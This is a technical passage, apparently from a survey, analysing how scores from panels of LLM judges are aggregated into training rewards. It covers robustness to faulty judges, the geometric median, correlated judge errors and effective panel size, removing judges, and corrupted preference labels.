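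If the judge had failed on all four answers, and would otherwise have given each a 3, all four rewards would have fallen by 0.3 and the update would have stayed the same. An occasional failure can therefore be worse than a constant one for a policy trained with GRPO. With a constant failure, training still loses any information the judge's scores would have provided about the answers, which the next section covers.

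### Distortions that preserve the order of scores

Sprejer and colleagues tested milder faults than false zeros. They applied five transformations to the judges' scores, each at several strengths. One imitates judges that have become too critical, another imitates judges that are too generous, and a third imitates judges that avoid both ends of the scale. The other two move the scores up or down. All five change the scale but not a judge's ranking of the answers.

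The R² of the plain mean fell by up to 40%. If the 40% is relative, R² fell from 0.498 to as low as about 0.30. The learned aggregators (the GAM, the neural network and linear regression) stayed fairly stable, the GAM most of all. The paper attributes this to fitting, which adjusts these models to how each judge uses its scale, whereas the mean treats all judges as using the same one.

Part of the mean's loss would not matter for a policy trained with GRPO, because a constant shift in the reward does not affect GRPO training unless it pushes some scores to the end of the scale.

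The paper does not state whether the researchers fitted the learned aggregators on clean scores and kept them frozen when the judges changed, or refitted them on the distorted scores. This affects how to interpret the aggregators' success. The paper's explanation suggests refitting, because it says that the models learn to compensate "during training", and they could not learn to compensate for a distortion that was absent from the training data.

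The other clue is that linear regression also stayed stable. A frozen straight line through the panel's mean score passes on any shift in the mean, multiplied by the line's slope. The line's R² on clean labels (0.544, if the reported figure applies to it) is close to the rescaled mean's 0.498. This is possible only if the slope is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the fixed stretch of 2.5 that the rescaled mean uses. A frozen line should therefore have lost accuracy along with the mean. Neither clue is conclusive, so anyone who wants to rely on the result should first check the project's public code to see which of the two procedures it uses.

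### Refitted aggregators

If the aggregators were refitted, the result is close to a mathematical certainty. Suppose a distortion h replaces each score s from one judge with h(s), and a higher s always gives a higher h(s). Then h has an inverse, and a GAM that had the curve g for this judge can use a new curve:

g_new(h(s)) = g(s)

Every prediction is then the same as before. For example, a judge that has become too generous might turn each score s into 2√s, so that 1 becomes 2, 2.25 becomes 3, and 4 stays at 4. The new curve can square the distorted score and divide by 4, then apply the old curve. A neural network can approximate the same correction. A weighted sum can exactly undo a shift or a stretch, but it can't exactly undo a nonlinear change like this one.

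In practice the repair can be slightly imperfect. Smooth curves with few building blocks may not follow a sharp bend. If a shift pushes scores of 3.7 and 4.0 to the top of the scale, they become equal and no curve can separate them again. Apart from such losses, this kind of test mainly confirms that the fitting procedure works.

Faustino expected something similar in his earlier post. He wrote that if every judge had a bad rubric but the preference labels stayed the same, the model should in theory learn to treat a bad judge's high score as a low one. He also noted that any change to the set of judges requires retraining. Refitting the model takes little compute, and the developer can reuse the old labels, but has to notice the change and run the changed judge on the labeled answers. With the study's data, that would take about 1,600 calls for each changed judge.

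Refitting cannot undo a perturbation that depends on something other than the score. Suppose two answers both deserve 3.0 for clarity, but the judge gives one of them 2.0 because of its blank lines. The aggregator receives only the scores, so it can't distinguish this 2.0 from a deserved one, and a correction that raises the first would raise the second too. Refitting can't undo the faults in the melatonin case or in unreadable output either, because they change the scores of some answers but not of others with the same true score. Of the causes described above, replacing the judge's model most resembles the distortions that Sprejer and colleagues simulated.

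### Frozen aggregators

A developer who doesn't notice a change in the judges will keep using the old aggregator. For a weighted sum, the resulting error is easy to derive. If judge k's score changes by δ_k, then

change in reward = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_K δ_K

For the mean, each weight is 1/K. If the fitted weights are positive and also add up to 1, three cases follow:

- If all the judges shift by the same δ, both rewards change by δ.
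- If only judge j shifts, the fitted reward changes by w_jδ and the mean by δ/K. The fitted sum is better protected only when w_j is below 1/K.
- If one judge shifts and each is equally likely to be the one, the average size of the change is |δ|/K for both. The average squared change is δ²(w₁² + … + w_K²)/K for the fitted sum and δ²/K² for the mean. Since the squares of K weights that add up to 1 can't add up to less than 1/K, the fitted sum is never better on this measure and is worse whenever its weights are unequal.

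In the five-judge ibuprofen example, truthfulness had a weight of 0.40 and conciseness a weight of 0.05. A 3-point drop in the truthfulness judge's score lowers the weighted reward by 1.2, while the same drop in the conciseness judge's score lowers it by 0.15. Either drop would lower the mean by 0.6. If the drop is equally likely to affect any of the five judges, the weighted sum's typical error (the square root of the average squared change) is about 16% larger than the mean's.

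A frozen weighted sum therefore has no general advantage over the mean. It does better if low-weight judges tend to be the ones that fail, which is plausible when a judge was already erratic when the weights were fitted. But a judge can have a low weight for other reasons. Harmlessness contributed very little in the GAM that Sprejer and colleagues fitted, so that reward would barely change if the harmlessness judge broke, or if a working harmlessness judge found something dangerous.

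The effect of a shifted or false score is harder to predict with a GAM or a network. In a frozen GAM, a shift in a judge's scores changes the output a little where that judge's curve is flat and a lot where it is steep. A false zero may also fall where the curve was fitted to few examples, so the curve's value there could be almost anything. In a network, one faulty judge can change how much another judge's score affects the output. Section 2 described a hidden unit that computes max(0, truthfulness + helpfulness − 5). If the truthfulness score drops from 3.6 to 0, the unit's output is zero for every helpfulness score, because the highest possible score is 4.

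### The bias of the mean

Acharya and colleagues look for an aggregator that can withstand faulty judges without refitting. In their model, judge i fails on a given answer with probability α_i, and its average score when it fails is μ_i. Otherwise its score is correct on average. If y is the true score, the mean of K judges is off by an average of

bias = [α₁(μ₁ − y) + α₂(μ₂ − y) + … + α_K(μ_K − y)] / K

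If one judge out of ten always returns 0 and the true score is 3, the bias in the average score is (0 − 3)/10 = −0.3. If all ten judges return 0 in 3.38% of cases, the bias is 0.0338 × (0 − 3), or about −0.10. Adding judges averages out random errors, but even a hundred judges would have this same bias if they all failed in the same way at the same rate.

The paper makes a much stronger claim, that the bias of the mean is unbounded for any positive failure rate, no matter how many judges there are. To produce a bias of size B, the proof sets a faulty judge's average score K·B/α away from the truth, where K is the number of judges and α is the faulty judge's failure rate. With ten judges, a failure rate of 10% and a bias of 1 point, that score is 100 points from the truth. This is impossible on a scale from 0 to 4, and the paper itself defines true scores as lying between zero and a fixed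 maximum.

If the developer's program clips every score to a scale from 0 to M, then μ_i and y are at most M apart, and

|bias| ≤ M · (average failure rate of the judges)

On a 0-to-4 scale, a failure rate of 3.38% limits the bias to 0.14 points. The bias is therefore "unbounded" only if scores can fall outside the scale. The released data include a few such scores, but one line of code can clip them. The claim is correct that a larger panel with the same failure rate has the same bias. A bias of 0.14 may still be large enough to reorder answers with similar rewards.

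### The geometric median

The remedy that Acharya and colleagues propose is the geometric median. In their panels, all the judges share one rubric with several qualities, so each judge returns a list of scores, which one can treat as a point in space. The mean is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the judges' points. The geometric median is the point z with the smallest sum of plain distances:

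‖z − s₁‖ + ‖z − s₂‖ + … + ‖z − s_K‖

Squaring gives a distant judge a strong pull on the result. With plain distances, every judge pulls with the same force however far away it is. There is no closed formula for two or more qualities, but a short procedure, the Weiszfeld algorithm, finds the point:

1. Start at the mean.
2. Give each judge a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current point, with a small minimum distance to avoid division by zero.
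3. Move to the weighted average of the judges' scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the point hardly moves.

The paper illustrates the need for this with an example that scores two qualities, where the true score is (2.5, 2.5) and a faulty judge gives (0, 5). Suppose three sound judges give (2.7, 2.5), (2.4, 2.8) and (2.4, 2.2). With the faulty judge included, the mean is (1.88, 3.13), which is 0.88 from the true score. The faulty judge is farthest from this mean, so its weight falls from 25% to about 10%, and the first step moves the estimate to (2.24, 2.79). The procedure ends at (2.40, 2.78), which is 0.30 from the true score.

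Acharya and colleagues argue that an ordinary median, taken separately for each quality, would not cope with (0, 5) because 0 and 5 are each plausible scores. But the ordinary median is found by counting how many scores lie on each side, so a single extreme score has no more influence than a slightly low or high one, whether or not it is plausible. In this example the ordinary median is (2.40, 2.65), which is 0.18 from the truth and closer than the geometric median. The geometric median could be closer with other scores, but the faulty judge in the paper's example is not a reason to prefer it.

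The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad inputs that can push it arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean it is 1/K, because one judge with a large enough error is sufficient. For both medians it is about one half, which means five faulty judges out of ten or two out of three. A smaller group can't outweigh the rest, because each judge has the same pull on a median however large its error. On a clipped scale no estimate can go arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point is the share of faulty judges that can move the result to the end of the scale.

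The medians can still be wrong when most judges are sound. If at least a share 1 − α of the scores lie within a distance r of the truth, and α is below one half, the geometric median is guaranteed to lie within

r · (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

For α = 0.3 this is about 1.11r. The guarantee is limited by how closely the sound judges agree with the truth, and adding more judges of the same quality doesn't improve it. It also gives no protection when most judges err together, as could happen if the same layout misleads them.

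### Experiments with injected faults

To test the method, Acharya and colleagues formed four panels of three judges and replaced 0% to 50% of the individual judges' scores with faulty ones. They measured the typical error against the reference scores of HelpSteer 2, HelpSteer 3 and UltraFeedback. The results differ greatly between the four kinds of fault they tested.

| Injected fault | Geometric median compared with the mean |
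|---|---|
| Every score set to 0 | Small difference |
| Scores inverted (high for low) | Small difference |
| Each quality set at random to the lowest or highest score | Better |
| Scores far outside the scale | Better by a factor of ten to a thousand |

The geometric median's large advantage in the last row comes from scores that a real pipeline should never accept. On HelpSteer 2, where the scale ends at 4, making 40% of scores faulty gave a typical error of about 4,951 points for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median. Clipping the scores to that scale would have removed most of both errors.

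The random extremes are a fairer test because they stay on the scale. When 30% of scores were faulty, a panel of small judges with 38 billion parameters in total had a typical error of 1.18 with the geometric median, 19% lower than the error of about 1.45 with the mean. The ordinary median matched the geometric median on the other faults but did worse on this one, which is some evidence for using the geometric median.

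The same panel also had a lower error than Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters, whose error was 1.55. This is weak evidence of the quality of small judges, because 30% of the large judge's scores were also replaced and there were no other judges to offset the replaced scores.

False zeros are the one fault in the table whose natural rate the paper measured, and here the robust method made little difference. The paper suggests that zeros leave the mean unchanged when they sit at the midpoint of the scale, but on HelpSteer 2 the midpoint is 2. The small size of the panels offers a better explanation. Suppose three judges would all give the true score T, but each independently returns 0 with probability r. The average squared errors are then

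mean: T²(r + 2r²)/3

median: T²(3r² − 2r³)

The median ignores a single zero, but when two judges fail it falls all the way to zero, while the mean keeps a third of the true score. The two errors are equal at r = 1/6. For a true score of 3 and a failure rate of 30%, the typical error is 1.2 for the mean and 1.4 for the median. At the measured rate of 3.38%, it is 0.33 for the mean and 0.17 for the median. Sweeping the rate up to 50% therefore hides much of the median's benefit at realistic rates. (The geometric median behaves in the same way here, since two judges in the same place outvote the third.)

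The mean did slightly better in a control experiment where the researchers injected the true score plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.8 and clipped to the scale, instead of a gross fault. Averaging is the best way to combine scores whose errors are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. With three such judges, an ordinary median's typical error is about 16% larger than the mean's. All the aggregators improved as the share of injected scores rose, so the judges' real scores must have been further from the reference than the injected ones. With no injected faults, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% larger than the mean's, and the median increase was 0.9%.

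Acharya and colleagues recommend the geometric median as the default because that drawback is small. The advice fits panels whose judges all apply one rubric, but it doesn't carry over directly to the ten different rubrics that Sprejer and colleagues used. With only one score per judge, the geometric median is the ordinary median, and it has the weakness that section 2 described for such panels. A developer could instead run three models on each rubric, take the median within each rubric, and pass the ten medians to a fitted aggregator, which would require three times as many judge calls.

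Unreadable output has a simpler fix. The program that reads the scores can detect when it fails to read one, and the released data flag these cases. The program can then query the judge again or, if the judges share a rubric, average the remaining scores. In the ten-judge example above, leaving out the failed judge would have kept the mean at exactly 3.0. The experiments compare the geometric median with the plain mean and the ordinary median, but not with a mean that leaves out the flagged scores.

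## What is lost when a judge is removed?

A developer may drop a judge to save money, or lose one because a company withdraws the model behind it. Unlike a judge that returns zeros, a missing judge adds no false scores, but the reward still changes. If the aggregator is the plain mean of K judges and judge j leaves the panel, then

change in reward = (old mean − s_j) / (K − 1)

In the five-judge ibuprofen example, the short answer had a mean score of 2.88 and the long answer had 2.70. The conciseness judge gave the short answer 3.6 and the long answer 0.9. Without that judge, the short answer's mean falls to 2.70 and the long answer's rises to 3.15. The long answer now ranks first, so training would push the policy toward longer answers.

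The conciseness judge mattered this much because no other judge had its rubric. When all the judges share a rubric, removing one loses only an additional judgment under that rubric. The value of that judgment depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes.

### The effective number of judges

Suppose k judges score the same quality. Each judge's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. Then

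variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

For n independent judges the variance would be σ²/n. The effective number of judges is the n that makes the two equal:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The effective number of judges is k when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. As k grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.5, a thousand judges are worth no more than two independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The main task was natural language inference, in which the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets, though in one, AlphaNLI, the judge instead picks the better of two hypotheses. Each item had labels from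 100 people, and Kohli counted an error when a judge disagreed with the most common label. A fourth test used RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt, as a judge in preference training would.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes of nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
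| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, nine judges carry about as much information as two independent ones, and their vote beats the best judge by only 0.2 points. On the other three datasets, the best judge beats the vote. But a developer needs labels to find out which judge is best, and the best judge varied by dataset. Qwen3-32B led on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on SNLI and RewardBench.

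Kohli produced the predictions in the last row by sorting the items into three bands according to how much people disagreed about them, estimating each judge's pattern of errors within each band, and simulating votes in which the judges erred independently. The 22-point gap on MNLI is the difference between that simulation and the real vote, and it probably overstates the improvement possible with better judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, but on 22 of those no label had the support of half the annotators, so calling the judges wrong means little there. The judges' errors were also correlated on less ambiguous items, since the panel had just 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

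Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the sampling temperature barely changed the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Even when all nine judges gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Training methods that discard answers on which judges disagree, as the best two-judge panel of Liu and colleagues did, will therefore keep many of the judges' shared mistakes.

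### From nine judges to eight

Kohli also computed the effective number for every possible smaller panel of the nine judges on MNLI. These are the averages, with the loss from removing one more judge:

| Judges | Effective votes | Loss from removing one |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.18 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.45 |

Going from nine judges to eight costs 0.04 votes, and going from three to two costs 0.24, six times as much. For a reward that averages scores, the typical error would grow by about 1% in the first case and 8% in the second. The formula gives the same picture, because the loss from removing the k-th judge is

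(1 − ρ) / [(1 + (k − 1)ρ)(1 + (k − 2)ρ)]

and the denominator grows roughly with the square of k.

Much larger panels gain almost nothing on this measure. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three inference datasets and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They point out that the count depends on the panel's purpose. The 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels when the aim was to reproduce how 100 people's labels divide among the options, rather than just to pick the most common one. They extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar judges would raise that to between 2.4 and 4.0.

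Some pairs of judges are far from these averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error correlation of 0.603, so together they had only 2/1.603 = 1.25 effective votes. Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of 0.161 and 1.72 effective votes, slightly more than the average panel of three. Choosing judges from different companies isn't a reliable way to find pairs with low correlation. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the seven that remained had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average panel of seven.

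Kohli then removed each of the nine judges in turn, in a true leave-one-out test. Accuracy rose in six cases and fell in three. Most changes were under one point, which is small for 1,000 items, and a panel of eight can tie, so the tie-breaking rule adds some noise. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the largest gain, 1.3 points (95% interval 0.1 to 2.6), but luck may account for part of it because it is the largest of nine results. The three losses are easier to explain, because two of them came from removing the two most accurate judges, Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Maverick.

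The effective number of votes predicted these results poorly. Removing Gemini lowered it by 0.04 but raised accuracy, and removing GPT-4o-mini lowered it by 0.08 but raised accuracy by 0.7 points. The formula measures how independent the judges' errors are, not how many errors each judge makes, so an inaccurate judge with unusual errors can raise the number without improving the vote.

Li and colleagues looked at both properties together. They began with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and another measure of diversity, based on how many different directions the judges' errors take, rose by 25% to 56%. The removed judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements ranked between fifteenth and thirty-second. The smallest accuracy gains are about one item in a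 thousand, which a search through many panels could find by chance. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose which judge to remove by individual accuracy alone, because removing a strong judge may do the least harm if it repeats another strong judge's mistakes.

### The case for panels

The argument for panels goes back to Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Their panel consisted of three small models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and they compared it with GPT-4, then the usual judge. On three question-answering datasets, each judge decided whether an answer matched a reference answer. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, the judges' scores produced a ranking of models. The table shows agreement with human annotators for the first three columns (Cohen's kappa) and correlation with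 the human ranking for the last:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in every comparison and cost about one seventh to one eighth as much. Part of GPT-4's weakness came from the prompt. After Verga and colleagues added an instruction not to overthink, GPT-4's kappa on Natural Questions rose to 0.725, close to that of the individual small models.

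Kohli reconciles the two studies by describing the earlier one as a comparison with the average judge. But the earlier study's tables give the numbers for each member, and the panel beat its best member in three of the four columns. The gains on the first two datasets were only 0.014 and 0.004, about what one would expect from two effective votes, but the difference on Chatbot Arena was larger. Differences between the studies' tasks and panels may help explain their results. The earlier panel's three members were close in quality, while Kohli's best judge on SNLI was so far ahead that it was usually right when the other eight outvoted it.

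A panel can also dilute a judge's preference for its own answers. Verga and colleagues found that, on one of their harder question sets, a model's accuracy was most overestimated relative to the human figure when the model judged itself. On HotpotQA, the differences between the judge's accuracy estimates and the human ones had a spread of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. When a panel supplies the reward, this suggests caution about removing the only judges unrelated to the policy, even if their errors overlap with those of the other judges.

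### Separating shared errors from quality

If judges share errors, a better aggregator might recognise the shared part and subtract it. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, develop the approach of *From Many Voices to One*, which section 2 introduced. Their method for numerical scores needs no labels and works in four steps:

1. Compute how each pair of judges' scores is related once the other judges' scores are held fixed.
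2. Split this table of relations into direct links between particular judges and the traces of a few hidden factors that affect many judges.
3. Treat the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as sources of shared error.
4. Weight the judges by how strongly the quality factor appears in their scores.

On a set of peer reviews, one factor that the method set aside had a correlation of 0.49 with text length, so the method does seem to pick up the kind of bias that a plain mean passes on. The third step is risky because, if the judges' scores depend more on length than on quality, the method will treat length as quality and reward it. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the method's choice of factor against a small set of human-rated answers.

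They report up to 26.8% less error than existing methods. That figure comes from UltraFeedback, where the average error was 0.851 with a majority vote and 0.623 with their method. A vote is a crude way to combine numerical scores. The plain mean had an error of 0.686, so their method's error was 9% lower than the mean's. Across all six scoring datasets, it was 5% to 33% lower. A second version of the method, for yes-or-no judgments and preferences, was more accurate than the mean on all six datasets of that kind. The version for numerical scores was less accurate than the mean on three of those six, and on one of them its accuracy fell to 54.3%, against 63.4% for the mean.

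Kohli seems to find the opposite, that established aggregation methods close at most 11% of the gap between the real vote and the independent prediction. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the 11% is a share of that gap, while the 9% improvement over the mean on UltraFeedback is a share of the error. A useful reduction in error can leave most of the gap open. On AlphaNLI, the source of the 11% figure, the Dawid–Skene method raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, which closed about a tenth of the 7.6-point gap and removed 7% of the errors. If a method removed 9% of the errors on MNLI, accuracy would rise by about 2.6 points, which would close 12% of the 22-point gap. This comparison is rough, because one study counts wrong labels and the other measures distances between scores.

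The bases don't explain everything. On a set of paired summaries, the second version of CARE raised accuracy from 68.3% with the mean to 81.4%, which removes 41% of the errors. No improvement in Kohli's results is close to that size, but Kohli did not test CARE. Kohli did test the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes and assumes that judges err independently once the true answer is fixed. That assumption fails on these panels, so the method's poor results are weak evidence about CARE, which was built to work without the assumption. Kohli argues that CARE would meet the same limit because judges from the same family are hardly more correlated than others. This doesn't follow, because CARE looks for factors that any group of judges may share, whether or not they come from the same family.

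The panels also differed. Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 small models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, while Kohli's nine were mostly large commercial models or their open rivals. Small models probably vary more in quality, which leaves more to gain from good weights. The 11% also excludes a method that Kohli considered unstable, which chose weights from the correlations between judges' errors. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points. The results of CARE's two versions are similarly uneven. The disagreement would be easy to settle, because Li and colleagues have published their 32 judges' votes on the three inference datasets, and anyone could run CARE on those votes without calling any judges.

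When a judge is removed, any method loses information that the effective number of judges doesn't measure. CARE can separate a hidden factor, such as length, from quality only if enough judges respond to the two differently. A judge that seems redundant in a plain mean may be one of the few whose scores don't depend on length.

### Judges that debate

Developers can also let judges read each other's verdicts before the final score. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a debate in which a judge compares two answers, a critic challenges its verdict, and the judge keeps or revises it. They counted how often the final verdict stayed the same when they changed something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers. They also lengthened one answer, told the judge which answer most people preferred, or asked it to reason first.

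Before any debate, a 32-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict in 77.2% of cases when the answers were swapped. After one round of debate, this fell to 69.6% with a copy of the same model as critic and to 59.4% with DeepSeek-V3 as critic. Two more rounds recovered very little. The judge also did worse on the other three tests. Ma and colleagues interpret this as an amplification of bias, but noise would have the same effect. They encouraged the critic to disagree, and a critic that changed the judge's verdicts at random would make it less consistent on every test. Both bias and noise would make the reward worse.

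A "meta-judge", which reads several judges' verdicts and then picks one or writes its own, resisted bias better. It showed about as much bias as a single judge when it picked a verdict, and less when it wrote its own. In this design, as in panels that average scores, the judges don't influence each other before giving their verdicts.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared debates with panels on 650 questions, each with six answers. Two of their measures are the share of answer pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to give a ranking without contradictions. On an easy set, where the six answers came from models of very different strength, a panel of three weaker models improved on its best member by 13% on the first measure and 15% on the second. A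 panel of three strong models improved on its best member by 7% and 6%.

The hard set is closer to training, because all six answers came from one model, as they do in a GRPO group. On this set, both panels improved on their best member by only 2% to 4%, so removing the other two judges would have reduced consistency very little where it matters for a reward. These measures don't capture accuracy, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

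Debate made consistency much worse in three of four comparisons. For the smaller of two models, the share of changed verdicts rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easy set and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the hard one. The exception was the larger model on the hard set, where debate lowered the share from 64.9% to 51.8%. That improvement is doubtful because Feng and colleagues report 41.3% in their main results for the same model on the hard set without debate.

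### Which rubric can go?

The studies so far are about judges that all answer the same question. When each judge has a different rubric, a low correlation may just mean that the judges measure different things, and the effective number doesn't show which one to remove. With a fitted aggregator, a more natural test is to measure how much worse it predicts the labels without a given judge.

Sprejer and colleagues ranked their ten judges with the GAM, the additive model that fits one curve per judge. Truthfulness, instruction-following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency ranked highest, followed closely by creativity and helpfulness. Honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth contributed least. The researchers suggest that the ranking could help developers remove redundant judges, and call the low rank of harmlessness concerning for safety-critical uses.

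Their measure of importance is 1 − p, where p is the p-value of the judge's curve. This p-value is the probability of getting a curve at least this far from flat if the judge's scores added nothing to those of the other nine. 1 − p measures how sure one can be that the judge has some effect, not how large the effect is.

For a weighted sum, one can calculate the effect of removal directly. Let β_j be judge j's weight after rescaling all scores and labels to a standard deviation of 1, and let R_j² be the share of the variance in judge j's scores that the other judges' scores explain. If the developer removes the judge and refits the weights, then

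loss of R² = β_j² · (1 − R_j²)

A judge with β = 0.2 whose scores are 80% predictable from the others costs 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008, because the other judges take over most of its work. If the developer leaves the weights as they were and puts the judge's average score in place of the missing ones, the loss is the full 0.04. (Permutation importance, which Sprejer and colleagues propose as future work for their neural network, shuffles a judge's scores among the answers without refitting. Here it would show a loss of 0.08, ten times the cost of removing the judge and refitting.)

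The p-value depends on the same loss, but also on the number of answers n:

t² = loss of R² · (n − K − 1) / (1 − R²)

where a larger t means a smaller p-value. With 1,600 answers, ten judges and an R² of 0.575, this gives:

| Loss of R² from removing the judge | Importance, 1 − p |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.83 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 |
| 0.005 | 0.99998 |
| 0.05 | 1.00000 |

The last two judges look equally important, although removing one does ten times as much harm as removing the other. The test for a GAM's curves differs in detail but reaches its maximum in the same way. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing from the order of the top judges about which one's removal would do the most harm.

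The bottom of the ranking is more informative, because removing only one judge whose importance is clearly below 1 would barely lower R² on answers like these. Removing all three of the lowest judges together could lower it more. If two judges gave identical scores, each would look useless while the other was present, but removing both would lose everything they measured. Honesty may rank low because the truthfulness scores already contain most of the same information. If so, removing the truthfulness judge would move honesty up the ranking.

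Sprejer and colleagues repeated the analysis 20 times, with small changes to the smoothing and to the number of building blocks in each curve, and the ranking stayed stable. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on those settings, but it might change with another sample of prompts or another set of personas.

The study includes one smaller panel, a plain mean of the four judges whose rubrics match the original UltraFeedback categories: truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The study measures its reported 15% gain from learning against the mean of all ten judges, as the best fixed formula, so the four-judge mean can't have had an R² above 0.498. The smaller panel doesn't test the ranking of judges, because it keeps honesty, one of the three lowest-ranked, and drops clarity, conciseness and logical consistency, three of the highest-ranked. It also removes six judges at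 once, without refitting anything.

No published study appears to have removed rubric judges one at a time from a fitted aggregator, refitted it and reported the loss. Kohli's leave-one-out test covers only majority votes on a single question. Sprejer and colleagues could run the test with just ten more fits on scores they already have. The closest experiment with a trained policy is by Liu and colleagues, who found that the plain average of two judges trained a better policy than Gemini-2.5-flash-lite alone but a worse one than DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. Removing a judge therefore helped only when that judge was Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, which the developer could not have predicted from the size of the panel.

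### A judge for rare dangers

Even a proper leave-one-out test on ordinary prompts could underestimate the importance of the harmlessness judge. Suppose one answer in a thousand gives dangerous instructions that only this judge catches, and that removing the judge makes the reward for such an answer 6 points too high on the 10-point scale. The average squared error then rises by 36/1,000 = 0.036. If the labels have a variance of 4, R² falls by 0.009, which is well within the uncertainty of a test on 400 answers. A test set of that size also has a 67% chance of containing no such answer, in which case the measured loss would be zero.

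The fit has the same difficulty, because 1,600 answers would probably include only one or two dangerous ones. If nearly all the others get a high harmlessness score, the curve has very little data at the low end, and heavy smoothing will tend to flatten it. The judge may then have little effect on the reward even when it gives a dangerous answer a zero. The labels could add to the problem, because the personas rated how much they liked an answer, and a persona who wanted dangerous instructions might rate them highly. A low rank for harmlessness can therefore mean that the prompts were mostly safe, that the personas didn't mind harmful answers, or that other judges covered the same faults, and it is safe to remove the judge only in the last case.

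To tell these cases apart, a developer would have to repeat the test on prompts chosen to provoke harmful answers, with labels from people who were asked about harm. The effect of removing a judge also depends on the aggregator. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies committees of models that check database queries and accept a query only when every judge agrees. Under that rule, even a judge that objects once in a thousand cases decides the outcome whenever it is the only one to object, and removing it lets those queries through. A minimum score for the harmlessness judge would give it similar power over a reward, even if it adds little to R².

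## Why can aggregation not repair corrupted preference labels?

Refitting can undo many judge faults because the preference labels give it a fixed target. If the labels are wrong, refitting does harm because it changes how it treats sound judges until the reward matches the wrong labels.

### The contamination test

Sprejer and colleagues contaminated growing shares of their simulated labels in three ways and recorded how well the fitted aggregators still predicted preferences.

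| Contamination | What happens to a label | Reported R² |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | It moves at random by up to 3 points either way | Above 0.50 with 30% of labels contaminated |
| Offset | It moves by a set amount of up to 2 points | Below 0.40 with 50% contaminated |
| Compression | It moves from a 0–10 scale to a 2–8 scale | Below 0.40 with 50% contaminated |

Offset labels resemble those of a rater who is always too generous or too harsh, and compressed labels resemble those of a rater who avoids both ends of the scale. With clean labels, the two fitted aggregators had an R² of 0.575 and 0.578. The rescaled mean of the ten judges uses no labels, so its R² stays at 0.498 however bad the labels are. With half the labels offset or compressed, this mean predicted clean preferences better than the fitted aggregators did.

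The table alone can't show that noise is less harmful, because it compares noise at 30% with the other two faults at 50%. A short derivation can show this, as well as how much of the lost R² would matter to a policy.

### What a fitted aggregator learns

With enough data, minimising the squared error gives each combination of judge scores s the average label of the answers that have those scores. Call this average m(s) when the labels are clean. Now suppose that a randomly chosen share e of the labels is contaminated, and that d(s) is the average change to a contaminated label among answers with scores s. Then

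learned reward = m(s) + e · d(s)

The second term is error. It adds to the error that the aggregator already had, because clean labels deviate from m(s) by zero on average at every combination of scores. The result is

loss of R² = average of (e · d(s))² / variance of the clean labels

Because the contaminated share e is squared, doubling it quadruples the damage. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. A more flexible aggregator doesn't help either, because it can follow d(s) more closely and so learns a complicated pattern of corruption better than a simpler aggregator would.

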